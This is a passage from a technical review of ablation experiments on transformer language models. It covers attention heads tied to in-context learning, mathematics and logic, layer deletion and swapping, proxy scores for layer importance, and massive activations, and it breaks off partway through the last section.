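Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative value means the model gains more from the extra context. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlations and described their case as circumstantial. For example, induction heads form during the same short phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.

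### Taking the overlap out

A rival explanation appeared in 2023 and 2024, when two groups found heads whose outputs encode the task a prompt demonstrates. If the prompt lists words with their opposites, the summed output of these heads is a vector representing the task "give the opposite". Adding this "function vector" to the model's computation on another prompt can make the model do the task even if that prompt contains no useful examples.

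Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and added up the attention that the head paid to the correct next token:

$$S_{\mathrm{ind}}=\sum_{i=1}^{50}a_{r_i'\to r_{i+1}}$$

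Here $r_i'$ is the second copy of token $r_i$. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's activation with $\bar a$, its average over intact prompts for the task, and measured how far the output for the correct answer $y$ rose:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

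where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. They used 26 tasks for scoring and a different 19 for measuring the effects of ablation.

Yin and Steinhardt found that heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated, although few heads were at the very top on both. The top 2% of heads on each score had no overlap in seven models and an overlap of 5–15% in the other five. In most models, however, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top 10 or 20% of induction heads therefore also removes many of the strongest function vector heads.

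When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated heads by rank alone, without controlling for this confound, removing induction heads lowered task accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier researchers had reported. When they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still did substantial harm, and the gap between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally. The findings held when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

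The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from how in-context learning is measured. On the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the order reversed in the larger models, where ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean getting better at predicting a text as it goes on, while in the other paper it means picking up a task from examples.

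A head that scores high on both the induction and function vector measures might contribute through either behaviour, and excluding it from the ablation does not show which. The experiment shows that heads specialised in induction are largely dispensable for these tasks in the larger models, but it does not rule out that induction contributes in the heads that score high on both. Training records suggest that the two types of head are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000, and many function vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training.

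### Five heads for school mathematics

Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads that one skill depends on but others don't. A straightforward greedy search ablates each head in turn, selects the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats until it has selected five. This takes 5,120 evaluations of Llama-3.1-8B, while Bair and colleagues' method takes as few as 100.

The method borrows from compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. In each run they zeroed a different random subset of heads and recorded the accuracy. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, a subset held about 2% of the heads, or roughly 20, so each head was off in about two of the 100 runs. They then assumed that the effects of heads add up:

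$$y_i=\beta_0+\sum_j\Phi_{ij}x_j+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads ablated, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was ablated in that run, and $x_j$ is the effect of ablating head $j$. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ includes any interaction between heads.

A hundred equations cannot fix 1,024 unknown effects without a further constraint. Bair and colleagues used Lasso regression, which adds a penalty on the total size of the effects. With $n$ runs, it solves

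$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|x_j|$$

Suppose accuracy drops by 28 points in two runs and hardly changes in the rest. If one head was off in exactly those two runs, giving it an effect of −28 explains both drops with a penalty of $28\lambda$. Attributing each drop to a different head would raise the penalty to $56\lambda$, so the regression selects the single head. There is usually only one such candidate, because two random subsets of 20 heads rarely share more than one. The regression assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, so it may miss heads that can compensate for each other (a later section covers such backups).

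Zeroing the five heads that the method found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, originally 78.5%, by an average of 40.6 points. The average score on four general tests of language and knowledge fell by only 1.0 point. Mean ablation gave similar drops of 36.3 and 1.0 points. Removing the same heads lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, which suggests that they matter for calculation and not just for one dataset. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

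Removing five heads lowered GSM8K scores by 22.8 to 60.5 points across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The effect on other skills was less uniform. Removing five coding heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a programming benchmark by 11.7 points and Qwen2.5-3B's by 49.0.

Two of the mathematics heads, 15.13 and 16.21, account for most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier researchers had identified the same two heads by other methods and found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second. The rest of the list is less reliable. With 100 runs, the search found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues ablated heads one by one. The full greedy search also found a set whose removal did more damage, a drop of 55.4 points.

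The loss on general tests is small partly because of how the heads were selected. The search sometimes returned "universal" heads, whose removal harms many tasks, and Bair and colleagues took these off the lists. They also found that the model performed poorly when they kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, so the five heads are necessary for school mathematics but far from sufficient.

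### Heads for logical inference

A stricter control draws the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used this control in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, a study of puzzles with rules such as "If M and A then T". At each step of its written reasoning, the model must choose a known fact, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule to apply.

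For each of these choices, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts of equal length that differed only in the fact, rule or earlier choice behind the decision. They ran the model on the altered prompt, copied in one head's activation from the original run, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

$$\text{restored share}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

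where LD is the logit difference between the original choice and the altered one. Copying in the top 30 heads, about 3% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, restored nearly all of the preference for choosing facts and rules, and 60–85% of it for deciding whether to stop.

They then zeroed the top five heads (eight in phi-4) for reading the relevant information and for making each of the three choices, about 3% of all heads in total. The share of correct reasoning steps fell to almost nothing in every model. Removing 3% of heads at random did far less harm, even when each layer lost the same number of heads as before, so the heads' position in the network cannot explain the collapse. Zeroing only the heads for choosing a rule, about 1% of all heads, left between 0.1% and 8.4% of steps correct.

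The heads contribute to tasks other than logic. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the full set, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though by less, and the size of the drop varied between models. They note that zeroing the heads may have pushed the models off-distribution, which could account for some of the drop.

Using mean ablation, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that such separation depends on the model. They asked models to give the truth value of short logical expressions without writing out any reasoning. They sorted heads by attention pattern into three roles: marking the boundaries between clauses, gathering information within a clause, and attending back to the stated facts. They then removed the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads in each role and compared the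 effects with those of removing random heads that had none of these roles.

In two Qwen3 models, removing heads with a role did much more damage than removing random heads, and the fact-retrieval heads generally mattered most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage levelled off at eight heads, whatever their role. The intact model answered only 60–64% of these true-or-false questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose. Mistral 7B deteriorated sharply under both targeted and random removal, so a large drop after removing its fact-retrieval heads is weak evidence that those heads retrieve facts.

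### Heads that appear after training for reasoning

*Thinking Sparks!* used ablation to study what further training for reasoning adds to a model. It compared circuits before and after that training and labelled heads "emergent" if they appeared only in the later circuit. Supervised training on worked solutions produced many emergent heads that lasted, while reinforcement learning activated fewer and dropped many of them as training went on.

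The evidence that emergent heads carry the new ability is weaker. These are the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three mathematics competitions and a science test, GPQA, after zeroing roughly five to ten heads from each group:

| Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| Only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
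| From a trivia-question circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the emergent heads hurt performance more than removing the base model's heads on AIME, but less on AMC and GPQA. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is about one problem. Removing the trivia heads, which should have been a harmless comparison, destroyed performance on every benchmark. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing either the emergent heads or the base model's heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

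Mean ablation barely distinguished the emergent heads from the base model's heads. In a pilot on AMC, replacing five heads from either group with their average outputs lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50. *Thinking Sparks!* attributes this to the difficulty of finding a suitable average when prompts vary so much in length and content, and uses zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test. But a harsher test also causes more damage unrelated to the heads' function, and the table has no random control to show how much.

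### One head in 784

Mishra's study gives the clearest warning against judging a head's importance without controls. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the head that dominated the answer-token ranking, one of 784, lowered accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Mishra then removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Two of these removals changed accuracy by less than 2 points, but the third lowered it by 45.4 points.

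The damage from the three random heads averaged 14.9 points, but none of the individual results was close to that. The chosen head looks exceptional compared with the average, but the individual results leave open the possibility that it is one of several early heads that the model needs for any task. Mishra therefore draws no conclusion from the experiment.

Three random heads are too few for a comparison. If the chosen head were no different from $r$ random heads, removing it would still do the most damage with probability $1/(r+1)$, which is 25% when $r$ is 3. Lowering this to the conventional 5% requires 19 random heads. Mishra recommends 10 to 20 from each band of layers.

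The layer bands matter because damaging heads cluster in particular layers. In the three Llama models that Bair and colleagues tested, every universal head was in one of the first two layers. Removing head 1.29 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 77.3 points, more than removing the five mathematics heads together, but it also lowered the score on the general tests by 37.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B has three such heads among 1,024, so a random set of five has only about a 1.5% chance of including one. Removing a control set drawn from the whole model will therefore almost always seem to do little damage, and any early head will seem special by comparison. A layer-matched control has a fair chance of including universal heads. The same kind of experiment showed a clear difference in the smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing one head lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, while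 removing each of three random early heads changed it by less than 5 points.

### Lost ability and lost format

A score near zero can mean that the model has lost an ability or that it no longer produces an answer that the scoring program can read. If a share $v$ of outputs has the expected format, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}=v\,a_{\text{valid}}+(1-v)\,a_{\text{invalid}}$$

where $a_{\text{valid}}$ and $a_{\text{invalid}}$ are the accuracies on outputs with and without that format. A fall in $a_{\text{valid}}$ is better evidence of lost ability than a fall in $v$.

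Removing the universal head 1.29 from Llama-3.1-8B severely disrupted its output. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one programming benchmark it answered every question with the same function for testing prime numbers, and on another it printed strings of backticks. Its score of zero on programming is therefore weak evidence that it could no longer program. Mishra did not check whether the 7-billion-parameter model's fall to 1.4% reflected a similar breakdown in output.

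In the pruning experiments, Mishra checked how many outputs were in a readable format. Only 56–64% were after ranking by answer tokens, compared with more than 97% after ranking by reasoning tokens. But accuracy had fallen close to chance, so most of the readable answers must have been wrong too.

Nguyen and colleagues report the two quantities separately for their logic heads. The table gives results after removing all of these heads, for the team's own puzzles and for ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented categories.

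| Model | Puzzles: valid format | Puzzles: correct steps in valid outputs | ProntoQA: valid format | ProntoQA: accuracy in valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.3% | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| phi-4 | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 35.1% |

On the puzzles, three of the four models still followed the format but no longer reasoned correctly. In one ProntoQA problem, given that Rex is a "jompus", the damaged phi-4 concluded that Rex is a "numpus", although the rule it cited was only that each numpus is fruity. It then added the false conclusion to its list of facts and continued in the proper notation. Qwen3-4B also failed to follow the format, so its score of zero is much harder to interpret.

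Even the "valid" column can mislead, because the check only tests whether each line fits a template. Llama-3.1-8B passed this check on every ProntoQA question but got none right, although guessing would have scored about 50%. It wrote well-formed steps in a loop until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer.

Some heads can also matter for a question format rather than a subject. Bair and colleagues found that, in the two smallest Llama models, removing a single head reduced the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while the average of three other general tests barely changed. The same head was necessary for multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. They suggest that the head is used for the question format these tests share. If only biology had been tested, the head might have been mistaken for one specific to biology.

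## Removing and reordering whole layers

Deleting a layer removes an attention block with all its heads and the MLP block that follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads and makes up about a thirtieth of the network. Most language models keep working after losing almost any single layer. Some researchers have concluded from such experiments that deep layers do very little, while others, using different tests, have found that they matter more than most.

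### Deleting, swapping and replacing

Let $f_\ell(x_\ell)$ be everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, so that

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ sets $x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell$, so the next layer receives the residual stream that layer $\ell$ would have received. An experimenter can also swap two layers or replace one layer's weights with a copy of another's.

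The toy model with final stream $x+xA+xB+xAB$ shows how these operations differ, if $A$ and $B$ now stand for whole layers:

| Operation | Final stream |
|---|---|
| None | $x+xA+xB+xAB$ |
| Delete $A$ | $x+xB$ |
| Swap $A$ and $B$ | $x+xA+xB+xBA$ |
| Replace $B$ with a copy of $A$ | $x+2xA+xAA$ |

Deleting layer $A$ removes both $xA$ and $xAB$, as with a single head. Swapping $A$ and $B$ keeps each layer's own contribution and changes only the term in which one layer works on the other's output. Replacing $B$ with a copy of $A$ removes everything $B$ did and applies $A$ twice.

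Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from image classifiers a year before the first transformer. They compared VGG, a network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, with a residual network of 54 blocks. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect.

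Veit and colleagues explain this by multiplying out the sum, as in the toy model. A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks, while deleting a block from a residual network leaves half of the paths intact. After they deleted ten of the 54 blocks, about one path in a thousand remained, but the network still classified roughly 80% of images correctly. The error also rose gradually as they shuffled more blocks. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer, in which removing a few models changes the result little.

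Counting paths cannot explain why some layers matter more than others, because every block lies on exactly half of the paths. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue that deleting a layer should do little harm if it barely changes the residual stream, since the next layer then receives nearly its usual input. They also expect early deletions to do more harm than late ones, because the error passes through more layers.

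### Deletions and swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the modified models on a million tokens of text without retraining them. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

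The first layer was an exception, because deleting or swapping it spread the models' probability over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions largely stayed the same. Among the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, as expected from the toy model. GPT-2 was also more robust in general. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because its developers trained it with dropout and because it has fewer parameters per layer, but they did not test either explanation.

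They propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Losing the first layer is catastrophic, and early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what the text is about | Earlier studies could read more information from the stream here, but its implied prediction barely improves |
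| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, more neurons promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The "implied prediction" comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last.

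The deletions alone support only part of this account. They show that the first layer matters far more than the middle ones, as does the order of the last two layers in Pythia. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. The robustness of the middle layers is consistent with components voting on a prediction, but also with layers doing specialised work that most of the million tokens don't need. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may hide effects on particular kinds of token, and that the stages overlap.

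The collapse in performance after removing the first layer is not specific evidence that this layer joins tokens into words. Removing it leaves the residual stream off-distribution for every later layer, so performance would collapse whatever the first layer did, as long as later layers relied on it. The evidence is better for voting, where several neurons jointly determine the predicted token. Classifiers that read several promoting or suppressing neurons together were better at predicting whether the next token completes a word ending in "-ing" than classifiers that read only one.

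### Choosing an answer and writing one

Averages over ordinary text may miss what a layer does for a particular task, and results on a task depend on how the experimenter scores it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two were likelihood scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and the third scored answers that the model wrote freely.

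Under both likelihood scores, only removing the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the models wrote their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions and the removed layers were the same, so the difference must come from the scoring.

Likelihood scoring tolerates more damage than written answers do because the correct option only has to remain more likely than the others, even if the margin shrinks. A written answer can fail at any token. If a damaged model made an acceptable choice 99% of the time at each step, it would get through 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time.

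Errors do not always build up like this. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning on MMLU, and its accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers. Their model was almost nine times larger, and they briefly retrained it after each removal. Before they removed any layers, it scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it didn't, so it had less accuracy to lose.

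Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval relies on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. In their retrieval task, KV retrieval, the model must find the value paired with a given key. Deleting one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while deleting any later layer had little effect. The older Llama-1 7B also lost accuracy when they deleted layer 8 or 10, but no single head in layer 8 accounted for a drop of more than about 0.05.

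Deleting certain layers of Qwen3-8B, most notably 6, 23 and 35, severely reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, with the worst drops exceeding 0.5. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. In layer 35, the last layer, ablating certain single heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6, while ablating most of the others made little difference. A few heads can therefore account for the damage from deleting the whole layer.

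This contrast between retrieval and reasoning could reflect the scoring as well as the task, because Song and colleagues scored KV retrieval only by likelihood and GSM8K only by written answers. Their MMLU results show that written answers make deep layers look more important. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and MathQA make a fairer comparison because both were scored by likelihood. Removing early layers lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 0.3, while removing later layers hardly changed it. MathQA accuracy fell by at most 0.06, but the drops continued into the middle layers. The task therefore seems to matter, but much less than the GSM8K results alone suggest.

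The results for the heads in layer 35 also require a check on the format of the answers, because heads in the last layer affect the output almost directly. The concentration did not appear in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the largest drops in accuracy from removing a single head were about 0.03 in layer 12 and 0.008 in layer 30. The drop of 0.008 is about ten of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set and could easily be chance.

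### Are deep layers redundant?

Gromov and colleagues and *ShortGPT* (2024) are the best-known evidence that models can do without many of their deep layers. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, found instead that the damage from deleting a layer rises with depth, once past the critical first layers. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, ranked the layers of one model by two measures of importance and got two lists with nothing in common. The four studies ran quite different experiments:

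| Study | Models | What they removed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Seven models, up to Llama-2-70B | A block of consecutive layers, usually followed by retraining | MMLU and other tests | 20–55% of layers could go before MMLU fell to chance |
| *ShortGPT* | Several language models | Layers that change the stream's direction least | Benchmarks | About 90% of performance left with 25% fewer parameters |
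| Chen and Wei | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and two of their own | One layer at a time | Perplexity | Damage rose with depth |
| Basu and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Four or eight layers, by two scores | Perplexity and four benchmarks | One score chose deep layers, the other mostly middle ones |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

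Retraining explains part of the conflict. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last, MMLU accuracy soon fell towards chance and the loss rose quickly. A small amount of retraining on ordinary web text reversed most of this damage. After retraining, this simple method worked about as well as choosing which layers to remove by how similar their input and output were. They conclude that retraining helps the newly adjacent layers work together rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Their main result therefore shows that a model can learn to work without its deep layers, which is compatible with Chen and Wei's finding that the intact model relies on them.

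Retraining is only part of the explanation. Without it, Gromov and colleagues did much better when they chose the block by similarity, removing the $n$ consecutive layers across which the stream's direction changed least. MMLU scores then stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B and about 20% in the Qwen models, after which scores dropped suddenly to chance. After retraining, the loss on ordinary text rose smoothly through the point where MMLU scores dropped.

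The effect of removing layers also depends on the benchmark. GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers from Llama-2-70B. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge needed for MMLU, while deeper layers do more of the reasoning. Song and colleagues' HellaSwag result does not fit this neatly, since deleting single middle or late layers from Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed the score. Removing a long block of layers could still lower the score even if removing any one of them does not, because later components can partly compensate for a small loss (a later section covers this self-repair).

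### Scores that stand in for deletion

Testing every combination of layers is too expensive, so researchers often use a score to predict which layers a model can lose. *ShortGPT* uses Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell=1-\mathbb E\left[\frac{x_\ell\cdot x_{\ell+1}}{\|x_\ell\|\,\|x_{\ell+1}\|}\right]$$

A layer's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the residual stream before and after the layer, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores zero.

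A layer that barely changes the stream's direction can still be important. Suppose the stream is $(10,0)$, a layer adds $(0,1)$, and the second coordinate is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The cosine is $10/\sqrt{101}\approx0.995$, so the layer's Block Influence is only 0.005, but deleting the layer removes the entire lead. The problem is worse in later layers, because the stream in most current models tends to grow from layer to layer, so the same addition turns it by a smaller angle.

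Basu and colleagues use a score based on how errors spread. They add a small disturbance $e$ at the embedding and follow it through the network. For each layer they compute

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\|e_{\ell+1}\|^2/\|x_{\ell+1}\|^2}{\|e_\ell\|^2/\|x_\ell\|^2}$$

The error grows relative to the stream when $\rho$ is above 1 and shrinks when $\rho$ is below 1. The method removes the layers with $\rho$ closest to 1. This score is also only a proxy, because a layer could leave the relative size of an error unchanged and still transform the stream a great deal.

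For removing eight of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, Block Influence selected layers 21 and 23–29, while the error score selected 7, 9–14 and 30. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 25.3 without the Block Influence layers and to 16.2 without the error-score layers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was slightly higher with Block Influence (59.9% against 58.3%), but with 300 questions per benchmark this gap could be chance. With only four layers removed, Block Influence had a clearer lead in accuracy (68.2% against 65.1%) and slightly worse perplexity. On Mistral 7B, it did better on both measures.

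Two scores can disagree completely about which layers to remove and still both find removable ones, because a model may have many removable layers. Basu and colleagues tested deleting 31 layers of Llama-2-7B one at a time, and 21 of those deletions raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Neither score predicted the damage from deleting a single layer well. The error score's correlation with the damage was 0.46 in Llama-2-7B and only 0.12 in Mistral 7B, and Block Influence had no significant correlation in either model.

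### Architecture and training

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), which tests experimental transformers, removing one layer did over three times as much damage in one training run as in another that differed only in its random seed. Zero and mean ablation ranked the layers similarly there, although they did different amounts of damage.

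The position of the normalisation step also affects how much damage deleting a layer does. Most current models normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. Chen and Wei trained a design called KEEL, which also normalises the stream after each addition, and compared it with a standard model trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Deleting shallow layers did more damage in KEEL than in the standard model, which suggests that KEEL's shallow layers were less redundant. In both designs, damage rose with depth after the first layer.

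Training objectives may matter even more. Diffusion language models learn to restore passages with many missing tokens. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped the layers that changed the residual stream's direction least, never two in a row. LLaDA, a diffusion model, kept 94% of its GSM8K performance with six layers skipped. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to predict one token after another, kept 82% with two skipped and only 42% with four.

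LLaDA's redundant layers were also early ones, the reverse of the usual finding. The two models differ in more than their training objective, but a third model helps to separate the causes. Dream-7B was initialized from Qwen2.5 and then trained as a diffusion model, and its layers still changed the residual stream in much the same pattern as Qwen2.5's. Goel and colleagues conclude that early training has a lasting effect on how a model uses its depth. They had only one diffusion model of comparable size trained from scratch, so the evidence for the effect of the objective itself comes from a single model.

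Falcon-H1 combines attention with state-space blocks, which carry information forward in a compact running memory. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing every state-space block in the first third of the model lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, roughly chance. Removing those in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. Removing attention also generally did more damage in earlier layers, except that removing it from the middle third reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

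### Two tests of whether layers are interchangeable

"Redundant" can mean that another layer could do the same job, or that the order of the layers doesn't matter. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measures these separately. Let $p$ be the intact model's predictions, $p_{i\leftarrow j}$ the predictions after copying layer $j$'s weights over layer $i$'s, and $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ the predictions after exchanging the two. The replacement and interchange distances are

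$$d_{\text{repl}}=\max\big(\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\;\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big)$$

$$d_{\text{inter}}=\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

In Garcia's experiments, swapping layers never did more damage than removing layers, since both swapped layers still run. The difference in damage grew as Pythia models trained, which fits the idea that layers start out alike and gradually specialise.

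Garcia then used each distance to decide which three layers to delete. The table also includes sets chosen by Block Influence and at random, with the increase in perplexity for each:

| Chosen by | Qwen3-8B: layers | Increase | Llama-3.1-8B: layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Block Influence | 7, 11, 17 | 20.3% | 2, 3, 5 | 489.5% |
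| Random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers selected using one test did almost five times as much damage as deleting those selected using the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layers were in different parts of the network depending on the test, but deleting either set did about the same damage.

The advantage of interchange looks smaller when compared with the random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, both tests did meaningfully better than chance with five layers removed, but not with three. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement test did worse than chance, and the 10.2% comes from choosing layers within one cluster. Spreading the interchange choices out gave 15.3%, close to the random set's result. Each model had only one random set, which is too few to show how much chance results vary.

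It is also hard to generalise from Block Influence's poor results. Garcia reports that it selects critical early layers for removal in all three larger models in this comparison, including Mistral 7B. But Basu and colleagues found that it worked best on Mistral 7B, where the most removable layers were deep. Both used the same formula, so presumably their implementations differed, or the text they used to compute the score did.

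Garcia argues that if two layers can be swapped without much effect, each must contribute almost independently of the other, which makes deletion safer. This does not follow in the toy model, where a swap changes nothing if $AB=BA$, even when $AB$ is large. If the two layers are identical, both distances are zero, but deleting one still removes $xA+xAA$, and the model may need both layers for a two-step computation.

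GPT-2 Medium shows the same limitation. Layers 4 and 5 were the most similar of all 276 pairs by the replacement test, with a distance of 0.036. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, only slightly less than the 5.4% from deleting layer 15, which was not in any of the ten most similar pairs. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised perplexity by 22.3%, more than the roughly 18% expected from multiplying their separate effects.

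Very different tests sometimes show that the same layer is important. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 6 alone raised perplexity by 73.9%, while deleting layer 17 raised it by 2.5%. Layer 6 is also one of the layers whose removal severely hurt performance on GSM8K in Song and colleagues' experiments.

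## Single weights and activations whose loss disables a model

A model that can lose a whole layer may still fail if it loses a single weight. Setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero raises perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. That weight produces one of a few extremely large activations in the residual stream, and most later attention blocks depend on them.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these numbers "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An "activation" here is a single entry of the residual stream at one token, not a component's whole output. It counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. In Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 entries per layer, at most four of them massive. The largest is above 2,000, while the median is 0.2.

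In Llama-2-7B, massive activations always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama-2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B also has them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, keep almost the same value through the middle layers, and shrink near the end.

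Sun and colleagues changed these entries only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question sets, where guessing would score about 40%.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-13B: perplexity | Llama-2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
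| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

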